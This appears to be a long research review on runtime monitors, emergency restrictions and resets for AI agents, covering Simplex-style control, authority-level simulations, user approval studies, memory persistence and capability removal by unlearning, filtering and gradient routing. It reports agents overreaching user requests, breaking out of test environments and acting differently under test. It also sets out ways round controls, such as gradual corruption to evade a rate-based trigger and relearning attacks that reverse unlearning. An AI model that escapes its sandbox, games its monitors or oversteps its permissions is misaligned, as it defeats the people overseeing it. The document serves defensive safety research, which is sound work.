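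The simulated rover travels at up to 0.8 meters per second and brakes at 1.6 meters per second squared, so it needs 0.2 meters to stop from full speed. The monitor adds a safety distance of 0.2 meters and a sensor margin of 0.01 meters. When the rover is at full speed, the monitor therefore takes over if the next action would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 meters. It hands control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away. The extra 0.4 meters is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps of 0.1 seconds each.

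Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming system for robots, prove that control can pass back and forth without the robot ever leaving its safe states. Let Δ be the time between the monitor's checks. The monitor takes over if any sequence of actions could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. It hands control back when the robot is in a smaller "safer" region. The proof needs three conditions:

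1. Starting from any safe state, the simple controller keeps the robot safe indefinitely.
2. Starting from the safer region, no controller, however bad, can leave the safe region within 2Δ.
3. The monitor runs every Δ, and the simple controller runs at least that often.

If the monitor hands control back, the second condition keeps the robot safe until the next check, whatever the complex controller does. At that check, the monitor either confirms that the robot has another 2Δ of safety or takes over. If it takes over, the third condition ensures that the simple controller acts before time runs out, and the first condition keeps the robot safe from then on. The proof doesn't depend on the complex controller's code, provided that the analysis includes every action it could output. A further condition, that the simple controller eventually steers the robot into the safer region, ensures that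 the complex controller gets control back, but isn't needed for safety.

The designs differ mainly in what ends the restriction:

| Design | The simple controller takes over when | The complex controller returns when |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | the next action would leave the recoverable region | a person re-enables it |
| Neural Simplex rover, at full speed | the next action would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m | every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away |
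| SOTER drone, steering | some action could cause a collision within 2Δ | no action could cause a collision within 2Δ |
| SOTER drone, battery | the charge might soon be too low for a safe landing | the charge is above 85% |

Returning control to the complex controller saved Desai and colleagues' drone a lot of time. The drone completed a test route in 24 seconds with the simple controller alone and in 14 seconds when the two shared control. The complex controller alone took 10 seconds but risked collisions. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the simple controllers took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times, and the complex ones had control more than 96% of the time.

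The drone also crashed 34 times. In every case, the monitor had signaled the takeover, but the computer did not run the simple controller soon enough. These crashes do not contradict the theorem, because the runs broke its third condition. The share of takeovers that failed was 31% if the 109 takeovers include the crashes and 24% if they do not. Desai and colleagues expect that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes, though they had not yet tried one.

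Phan and colleagues also tried to repair the complex controller before returning control to it. While the simple controller drives, their system records what the complex one would have done and retrains that controller with a penalty for dangerous choices. They tested the rover's complex controller by itself from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it chose an action that would have triggered a takeover fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

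In a second simulation, the main controller managed insulin for people with diabetes. The simple controller could only switch the pump off, since no pump can take back insulin it has already delivered, so the monitor had to block a dangerous dose before delivery. The researchers had deliberately undertrained the main controller, and it made an unrecoverable choice in all 1,000 test runs, but made none after they retrained it.

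According to Phan and colleagues, the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the monitor will take over again if the complex controller errs. This holds only when the takeover is reliable. A company that can't be sure of stopping its agent again has to be much more careful about restarting it.

### Applying the return condition to an agent

Lifting a restriction safely requires more than the end of an alarm. The payment block lifted automatically based on the hourly count, which shows only what the agent has done recently. SOTER's condition for lifting a restriction covers everything the agent could do before the monitor can stop it again.

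Suppose the monitor checks the accounts agent every minute, and the bank limits the agent to five payments a minute of up to €1,000 each. In two minutes, a hijacked agent could send at most €10,000 to thieves. If the company has decided it can bear total losses of €50,000, the monitor may let the agent send payments as long as losses so far are no more than €40,000, and must block them above that amount.

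A drone's simple controller can fly it away from a wall and then safely hand control back. But blocking payments only stops losses from growing. Once losses pass €40,000, the monitor cannot restore permission to make payments until someone recovers money or the company accepts a higher limit. A system that follows SOTER's rule will therefore behave like a latched one when harm cannot be undone.

The calculation also assumes that the monitor has an accurate record of the losses so far. A drone can measure its distance from a wall, but a company may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. Until the company can measure how close the agent is to serious harm, it has no sound basis for automatic return and needs a person to investigate.

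Engineers have begun to apply Simplex to AI agents anyway. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for engineering and operations in which learned agents handle most tasks, validated tools such as a collision-avoidance algorithm serve as the trusted alternative, and a rules engine selects between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly proposes letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold.

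The agent's freedom under this arrangement depends on the trusted fallback. Simplex can allow a complex controller only as much freedom as the certified region of its safe controller permits, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They enlarge that region by letting a mobile robot choose among several safe controllers. This approach suits collision avoidance because engineers can calculate when braking will prevent a collision. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for an agent that answers email, negotiates with suppliers and writes code.

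### Phones and blockchain lending: who holds the reset

Anti-theft locks on phones have to work against the person holding the device. California's SB 962, passed in 2014, requires smartphones sold in the state to include a lock that can make their essential features unusable to anyone without authorization. The lock must survive a hard reset, which returns the phone to its factory settings. It must also be reversible, so an owner who recovers the phone can use it again.

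Under the definitions used here, the phone lock is reversible but not one-way, because the owner can impose and lift it. That is reasonable, since the owner suffers the consequences of wrongly locking or unlocking the phone. The lock works only because the phone's own hardware and software enforce it, and a stolen copy of a model's weights comes with no equivalent.

Compound, a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain, uses a one-way restriction. Its "pause guardian" can suspend new loans and several other activities, but the code prevents it from resuming them. Only the service's administrator, which acts on a vote of Compound's token holders, can do that. As with the accounts agent's monitor, an attacker who took control of the guardian could therefore interrupt the service but not reopen it.

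The guardian also cannot stop customers from withdrawing their own assets. This protects customers from a mistaken or malicious guardian, much as a factory's emergency stop must leave trapped workers a way out. However, a thief who has acquired assets in the system may also be able to withdraw them. The one-way rule determines who can resume lending, but the designers had to decide separately which activities a pause should cover.

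### Vehicles: when the supposedly safe action is dangerous

A driverless car has no single action that is always safe. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible because it clears the road. According to Cruise's recall report to federal safety regulators, the car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Cruise changed the software to keep the car stationary in such cases.

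In Simplex terms, the fallback relied on the same mistaken model of the car's surroundings as the rest of the system. Checking the car's permissions would not have revealed the problem, since the car was allowed to pull over and usually should have been. ISO requires that a stop create no additional hazards, and pulling over did create one, but a designer can meet that requirement only by knowing what is around and under the machine.

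Staying still can also be the wrong choice. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled in the streets. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. So many cars asked at once that some answers came late, and the waiting cars made the congestion worse.

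Each car's caution was reasonable on its own. The fallback failed because one event made many cars need the same team of people at once. A company with hundreds of agents would face the same problem if a single alarm restricted all of them and each reset needed a person. It should therefore plan its staffing for a day when all its agents stop at once, rather than for an average day.

### What a press has that an AI system lacks

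Emergency stops work well on a press because engineers know its safe state: once its moving parts have stopped and cannot restart, it will not crush anyone. ISO's emergency-stop standard excludes machines for which a stop would not reduce the risk. For an AI system, the safe state depends on the job. Stopping an agent that pays invoices leaves suppliers unpaid, and a stopped self-driving car may block an ambulance.

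A press is also a single machine in one place, whereas a company may run forty copies of the same accounts agent, and stopping one leaves the other thirty-nine working. If the fault lies in the weights, all forty have it. *GURU* notes that nuclear engineers' main worry about shared failures in ordinary software is an error present in every identical copy, and that their established defense is to build the backup differently. By that standard, a second copy of the same model is a poor fallback, however quickly it can start.

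Having many copies does help the company test a repair at the reset. A factory with one press has to test the repair by running that press, but the company can return one of its forty agents to work with a low payment limit and keep the rest restricted while it watches that one.

Unlike a factory press, an AI agent may look for another way to finish its work. Some agents broke out of test environments in 2026, and an agent that can do that might also reach the program that restricts it. The factory rules guard against accidents and haste, but they do not cover a machine that can send its own reset command. For AI systems, the reset therefore has to sit where the agent has no permissions.

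## Simulations and user studies of tightening and restoring authority

Nobody can yet calculate when it is safe to restore an AI agent's authority, so researchers in 2026 used artificial data to test rules for withdrawing and restoring it. They also studied what people do when the software leaves the decision to them.

### Withdrawing authority at once and restoring it slowly

In a simulation from November 2026, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, examined a policy called TRAP. It gives an agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5, based on a readiness score that combines three measurements between 0 and 1:

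readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The levels meet at scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, so a score of 0.52 matches level 3 and a score of 0.22 matches level 1. At each interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, lower the agent to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at or below that level.
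2. If readiness has been at least 0.05 above the top of the current level for three intervals in a row, raise the agent by one level.
3. Otherwise, leave the level alone.

TRAP is reversible, because the same program tightens and loosens restrictions without anyone having to reset it. It relies on loosening them more slowly than it tightens them.

The researchers generated 100 artificial traces of 100 readings each. In every trace, the agent works normally at first, fails at interval 40 and begins to recover at interval 60. The researchers ran five policies on the same traces: the full version of TRAP, a version that uses only trust, a version that uses only risk, a symmetric rule that needs three readings in a row to move the level in either direction, and a static rule that never changes it.

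When the failure was sudden, TRAP restricted the agent in the same interval, while the symmetric rule took 2.00 intervals longer. TRAP also began restoring authority sooner, 10.72 intervals after recovery began, compared with 17.14 for the symmetric rule, though on 65 of the 99 traces where both rules began restoring, they did so in the same interval. TRAP is meant to restore authority slowly, but the rules suggest why it began sooner. If readiness falls to 0.18, TRAP puts the agent at level 0. The symmetric rule lowers the agent from a level only when readiness is more than 0.05 below that level's bottom edge, so the agent stops at level 1. TRAP can then take its first step up once readiness reaches 0.25, while the symmetric rule requires 0.40. But TRAP's first step only returns the agent to level 1, where the symmetric rule had kept it. The measure records only the first step up, so it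 doesn't show that agents get their permissions back sooner under TRAP.

Relying on one noisy signal worked badly. The version that used only the risk signal began restoring authority after 2.28 intervals, but it made about 24% of its upward moves while the agent was still failing. TRAP and the symmetric rule made no upward moves while the agent was failing.

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same deterioration over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals before recovery the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness score justified:

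| Deterioration | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Static rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.81 | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP did best when the failure was sudden, but when it was gradual, TRAP did about as badly as a rule that never restricts anything. Suppose readiness falls from 0.52 to 0.22. If this happens in one interval, the fall of 0.30 triggers the first rule, and the agent drops from level 3 to level 1. If it happens over five intervals, each fall of 0.06 is too small to trigger the first rule, and no other rule can lower the agent, so it stays at level 3 however far readiness falls. The symmetric rule compares readiness with the edge of the current level, so it lowers the agent after three readings below 0.45 and again after three below 0.30.

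TRAP's figure is lower for the slowest decline only because readiness took longer to fall below the level the agent held. An attacker who knew the rule could exploit it by corrupting the agent gradually.

A second trigger based on the level of readiness, rather than its rate of change, might solve this. Shihab and colleagues suggest one but did not test it. If TRAP kept its first rule and added the symmetric rule's method for lowering authority, it would still respond to sudden failures at once. It would respond to gradual ones about as late as the symmetric rule did, an average of 3.26, 5.27 and 8.85 intervals after the three declines began. A stricter trigger could lower the agent as soon as readiness fell below the threshold for its current level. That would eliminate excess authority as the researchers measure it, but an agent whose score wavered around 0.50 would drop to level 2 after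 a single reading of 0.49 and then need three consecutive readings of at least 0.55 to return.

The blind spot follows from TRAP's rules, so it would affect a real agent too. The traces can't show how often real agents fail gradually, because the researchers chose the failure patterns. They also can't show that the readiness score tracks danger, because "excess" authority means more than the score justifies, and TRAP uses the same score to make its decisions. The simulation included no AI agent, and the six levels have no actual permissions attached.

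### Who decides that the danger has passed

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a way to govern robots after deployment. Under its asymmetry principle, software automatically narrows a robot's authority once it confirms that the robot's behavior has drifted too far from its behavior during certification, but only a human review can widen that authority. Like Marín and Chaudhary, Eide and Holt consider a mistaken restriction easier to recover from than a mistaken expansion.

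They are also wary of good results. A robot that outperforms its certified scores may have improved, but its tasks may have become easier, or it may be getting worse at something nobody measures. A long run of good results therefore only makes the robot eligible for a review.

Eide and Holt reject the simplest design for such a control, which would tie a robot's authority to its worst result so far, because that result can never improve. False readings would gradually reduce the robot's authority, as under any tighten-only control that nobody can reset. ARC-2 instead sets a bad reading aside until a second reading or a check of its source confirms it. If a sensor took one reading a day and each reading had an independent 1% chance of being falsely bad, this would cut the yearly chance of a mistaken restriction from about 97% to below 4%. But a broken sensor may well give the same false reading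 twice.

Under Eide and Holt's proposal, a robot regains its authority by working first in a mode where people confirm every consequential action, then under full supervision for a trial period. An audit must then establish what went wrong and whether the operator has fixed it. If the operator has revoked the robot's authorization, the robot must also repeat its certification. Eide and Holt warn that without a credible way to regain authority, operators have a reason to avoid detection instead of correcting faults. They report no tests of the proposal and call this the proposal's most important gap.

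*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) instead treats authority as a "reversible governance state". The person or organization responsible for the agent sets a ceiling, and below it the software grants whatever authority the current evidence and the organization's policy support. Evidence can remain true but stop being relevant. For example, tests may show that an agent trades safely in calm markets. When markets become turbulent, those results no longer justify letting it trade alone, so the software reduces its authority even though the agent hasn't changed. When the markets calm down, the results become relevant again and the software can restore the agent's authority without a reset.

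Under ARC-2, a gradual change in a robot's surroundings doesn't by itself reduce the robot's authority, because the robot hasn't deteriorated. The operator must instead recertify it for the new conditions or revise the conditions in which it may work, and the robot could keep working with its old authority during that review. In an emergency, Shajari's approach of restricting first and reviewing afterward is safer, provided that the restriction itself does no harm.

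Shajari tested his design on trading software connected to a simulated broker:

| What changed | What the software did |
|---|---|
| The agent requested an options trade that its ceiling did not allow | Blocked the trade |
| A different model replaced the one the tests had covered | Reduced the agent's authority |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions | Cut the largest order from $10,000 to $1,000 and ended live trading |
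| The market returned to the tested conditions | Restored the agent's authority |
| The market moved outside the tested conditions, but under a more tolerant policy | Set the largest order at $5,000 and let live trading continue |
| The color theme of a dashboard changed | Nothing |
| The agent's authority shrank after the software had approved an order | Rejected the order before it reached the broker |

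The last result relies on a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. The software rejects any order that it approved under an earlier version. In the market test, the number started at 1, rose to 2 when the market changed and rose to 3 when it recovered. An order approved under version 1 would therefore still be rejected under version 3, even though the agent's authority had returned. This gives the same protection as the factory rule that resetting a machine must not restart it.

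However, if the market hovers at the edge of the tested conditions, the agent's authority could switch back and forth, and each switch would cancel all pending approvals. Shajari suggests waiting periods, or a stricter threshold for loosening than for tightening, but did not test either. He also points out that attackers could feed the system fake bad news to keep an agent restricted.

Shajari wrote the framework, the software and the tests. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they show that it responds as intended to a change it knows about, but not whether it would notice one in time. The simulated broker also couldn't reproduce a real broker accepting an order just as the agent's authority shrinks.

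A new approval also doesn't settle whether to retry an action that the restriction interrupted. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) distinguish between the software's saved progress, whether it may still send the action, any evidence that the action took effect, and whether it may settle any discrepancy. They ran 168 scenarios on each of two software platforms and found the same outcomes on both.

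Automatic restoration makes most sense when instruments can measure the reason for the restriction, such as market volatility. It makes less sense when the agent is under suspicion, because much of the evidence of its recovery would come from its own behavior. Shajari acknowledges that an agent that can tell tests from real operation might behave differently in each. ARC-2's human review suits that case better, but only if the reviewers refuse to restore authority when they should.

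### How people use the power to approve

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for, for example by buying $12 travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

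One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should act freely, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

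| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

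Of the 140 rules, 114 told the assistant to ask first. In total, 148 overreaching actions ran in this group. Users had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Users approved about two-thirds of the requests they received about overreaching actions, refusing 66 of 199.

Some of the difference in approval rates may come from who received the requests. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category were not asked about it, so those who received requests may have been more permissive from the start. But this can't explain why the rule-writing group as a whole let through 60% of overreaching actions when the first group let through 40%. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group late in the study without random assignment. Among the 94 people recruited before that, the gap between these two groups was 25 points, although only 16 of the 94 had written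 rules.

The assistant asked 56 times to do something that the participant had earlier said it should never do, and participants agreed 24 times. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but they were not asked for them. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, along with 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

Approving one of these actions resembles lifting an emergency restriction because a person decides whether a system may go ahead, and refusing delays something that looks useful. But lifting a restriction restores a whole set of permissions, often indefinitely. It also follows an alarm, so the person has a specific reason for suspicion and perhaps an investigator's report. This could make a finance director more careful than the participants were. On the other hand, a finance director may have unpaid suppliers calling, while the participants lost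 nothing by refusing. Many of the overreaching actions were also minor, and no real money or data was at risk. The 67% approval rate therefore can't serve as an estimate of q, the decision rule's probability that someone wrongly lifts a restriction.

The study is more directly relevant to an emergency mode that requires approval for each action. If the company responded to an alarm by having the accounts agent ask before every payment, the restriction would work only as well as the person answering judged each request. A mode that blocks new payments until a reset doesn't depend on repeated quick decisions.

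The average session lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some evidence from actual use. It examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often a request for approval prevented damage.

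*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. That complicates one of Yan's proposals, in which the system would detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to the same recipient, and suggest a standing permission. Approvals from a tired user would be poor evidence for loosening restrictions. Yan would have the user confirm each new rule, but this gives the same tired user another request to approve.

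*Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether someone could recover from an action's effects. A reset screen could do this by separating permissions for actions that are easy to reverse, such as drafting payments, from permissions for actions that may be hard to reverse, such as sending them.

### Restoring instructions without clearing memory

Even a well-judged reset may not bring back the agent's earlier behavior. Many agents keep notes on past work and read them before new tasks. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested whether restoring an agent's original instructions undoes a change in its behavior once these notes have built up.

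The original instructions told the agent to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced them with instructions to be decisive and keep caveats to a minimum. The agent then received a series of messages from users who wanted fast answers, and it could store these in its memory. Finally, Tallam restored the original instructions but left the memory in place. In each condition, the agent gave advice on five tasks, such as how to handle a suspicious payment, and a second model scored the answers from 1 to 7:

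| Instructions | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with current instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Built up | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Built up | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The new instructions raised the agent's decisiveness score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (about 68%) remained after Tallam restored the old instructions. An operator who checked only the instructions would have thought the agent was back to normal.

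The users' messages were close to instructions. One asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. The agent may have been following instructions it had stored in a second place, which is a simpler explanation than a lasting change of character but just as much of a problem for the operator. The experiment was also very small, with five tasks, one model answering and one model judging.

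A second experiment used two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and 240 responses. The memory contained 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks, and Tallam measured how far each response was from the original in meaning. After the restoration, GPT-4o-mini's responses were still on average 78% as far from the originals as they had been before the restoration, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 80% as far.

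This result is harder to interpret. With GPT-4o-mini, the distance was 0.149 after the restoration, almost the same as the 0.153 that the new instructions produced without any memory. The extra text in the prompt may have changed the answers regardless of its content. Tallam also compared each original response only with itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much two answers to an identical prompt normally differ.

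Neither experiment included a condition that restored the instructions and also cleared the memory. Because the models keep nothing between requests, this would have given them exactly the same input as at the start, and any remaining difference would have been random variation. Tallam plans a larger study that includes this condition and another that replaces the memory with neutral text of the same length, which should help show whether the memory's content matters or only its presence.

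Other work suggests the content does matter. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents in a simulated world learned to make extra building blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to break it. After the researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files, it built an average of two towers instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. An operator may therefore be able to delete one learned behavior and keep the rest, at least if the memory is readable text and the operator knows what to look for.

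Waiting for an agent to correct itself is less promising. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested agents with memories that conflicted with what they would otherwise have done. If the conflicting memory remained in place after an agent departed from its normal behavior, the agent returned to normal in only about 13% of cases for Qwen models and about 31% for Gemma 4 models.

Suppose a fraudulent email leads the accounts agent to note in its memory that a supplier's new bank account needs no further checks. The company blocks new payments, corrects the agent's instructions and resets it. The reset restores the agent's earlier permissions but leaves the note in memory, so the next invoice may send money to the thief. Before the reset, the company should save a copy of the memory for its investigators, then either delete the affected entries or go back to a version from before the email. Going back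 is more thorough if nobody can identify every affected entry, but it also erases anything useful the agent has learned since. The company can then test the agent with a similar email while it is still in "no new payments" mode.

This works only if the change is confined to files that the company can restore. Some agents also learn by retraining on their own experience, which changes the model's weights, and the company could not undo that change by deleting a line of text.

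## Experiments on removing capabilities from the model itself

Clearing an agent's notes doesn't change its weights, which hold what the model learned in training. If a model turns out to be good at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, its developer may want to remove that capability and keep the rest. In an emergency, the removal has to be both quick and lasting.

Researchers test whether a removal lasts by trying to reverse it. In a relearning test, they train the altered model further, usually on material about the removed topic, and measure how much training it needs to perform as well as an unaltered model. They often run the same test on a model that was never trained on the topic. If the altered model relearns much faster, it had kept some of the knowledge.

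### Training a model to refuse or to forget

Refusal training is the most familiar method. The developer shows the model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses similar requests. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says this about the company's own safeguards, and says that a determined attacker may still get past them.

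Unlearning is further training meant to erase the knowledge itself. The developer gathers one set of texts for the model to forget and another for it to retain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common methods. The first, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to minimize

error on the retain set − error on the forget set

so the model gets worse at the forget set while staying good at the retain set. Maximum entropy (MaxEnt) trains the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely when it meets text from the forget set. Representation misdirection (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activity on that text by pushing it in a random direction.

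Right after unlearning, a model can appear to know nothing about the removed subject. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, using four-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. After a standard unlearning method, the model scored 26%. Retraining it on a few dozen examples raised the score to 63%. The paper's own hardening method held the score to 36% in the same test. That is a real improvement, but an attacker could use far more examples.

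A model that scores higher after relearning may have kept the knowledge all along, or it may have learned it again from the new material. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two. Researchers make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and then ask about the others. If the model can answer, the retraining must have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. Deeb and Roger ran such tests in 2024 and found recovery rates above 88%.

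The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues restored an unlearned model's performance on biology questions by altering the signals inside it as it ran, without changing any weights. The model scored 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The researchers concluded that unlearning is about as easy to reverse as refusal training, because both mainly hide knowledge.

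An operator that keeps its weights secret may have less to fear from outside attackers than from its own next update, because further training on harmless, unrelated material can also undo unlearning. If a developer makes its model forget how to exploit software flaws and later retrains it to improve its French, the capability may return without anyone having decided to restore it, which makes unlearning a poor latched restriction.

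### Why matching behavior is not enough

Lee and colleagues showed why unlearning tends to fail. They trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly identical outputs, even on Korean text. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

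The researchers also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the original English-only model. Training a new model on another's outputs is called distillation. It passes on the first model's behavior but largely leaves out capabilities that don't appear in its outputs.

This suggests a two-step removal: make the model unlearn, then distill it into a new one. Because distilling into a completely new model costs a great deal of computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model and repairing it. If θ stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

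θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. Distillation then restores the useful behavior. A higher α makes the removal last better but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, for 60–80% of the computing.

The method did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. It slowed the return of weapons-related biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used in its original training.

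### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid the problem by never training the model on the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. A simple program searched each document for terms on a list. The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents.

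The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed topic, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Unrelated further training did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. They removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and tried to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medicine as an ordinary model would with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about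 1/30. The token-filtered model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and its performance on biology fell slightly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU.

After refusal training, Rathi and Radford's filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as their unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary questions. For this kind of filtering, the result contradicts some researchers' worry that a model must understand a dangerous topic to recognize and refuse questions about it.

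Filtering looks strong in comparisons with unlearning, but unlearning is very easy to undo. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that one of the long training runs in O'Brien and colleagues' tests would cost about $50, and that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

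They also ran their own experiment on models that learn patterns in proteins. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins, then trained them further on the missing proteins. Performance returned almost completely at every size. At 3 billion parameters, this further training cost $47 to $79 and used less than half a percent as many tokens as the original training. Further training on non-viral proteins alone also restored some of the lost ability to predict the effects of mutations.

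The cost rose with model size, from about $1 at 150 million parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. But even a thousandfold increase would bring it to about $80,000, which many companies and all governments could pay. Their figures leave out the cost of finding the right data. Most of the data on viral proteins is public, but data on other dangerous subjects may be scarce, and controlling access to it could then be more effective than the filter.

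Someone can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models used it about as well as an unfiltered model. An extra safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made this harder, but no combination of defenses they tested withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for the information may gain little from having a model relay it. The risk is greater with an agent that can look up information and act on it by itself, so an operator relying on a filtered model may still need to restrict the agent's web access.

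### Training knowledge into a part that can be deleted

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model, so no user can get it from the model, including vaccine researchers. Since 2024, researchers have tried to collect this knowledge in one part of a model, so that a developer can keep that part for trusted users and delete it for everyone else.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach. Training normally adjusts all of a model's weights a little after each piece of text, but gradient routing controls which weights each piece can change. In one test, the researchers directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from 20 virology-related words into a small group of its weights, then removed that group. Even after retraining on virology, the model's error on hazardous biology text was 0.182 higher than before, compared with 0.032 on general text.

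Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking in work with Anthropic. Their model had 254 million parameters and learned from the English Wikipedia, and the aim was to remove biology:

1. Before training, the researchers set aside a small part of every layer for biology.
2. When the model reads an article labeled as biology, only that part may change.
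3. On some of the other articles, that part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. After training, the researchers set every weight in the biology part to zero.

After the removal, the model needed 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 50. The removal method made the first model's training about 5–6% less efficient.

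Masking also works well despite labeling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in two languages, but left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it. Training on the labeled stories had concentrated Spanish in the parameters that were later deleted, and most of what the model learned from the unlabeled stories was stored there too.

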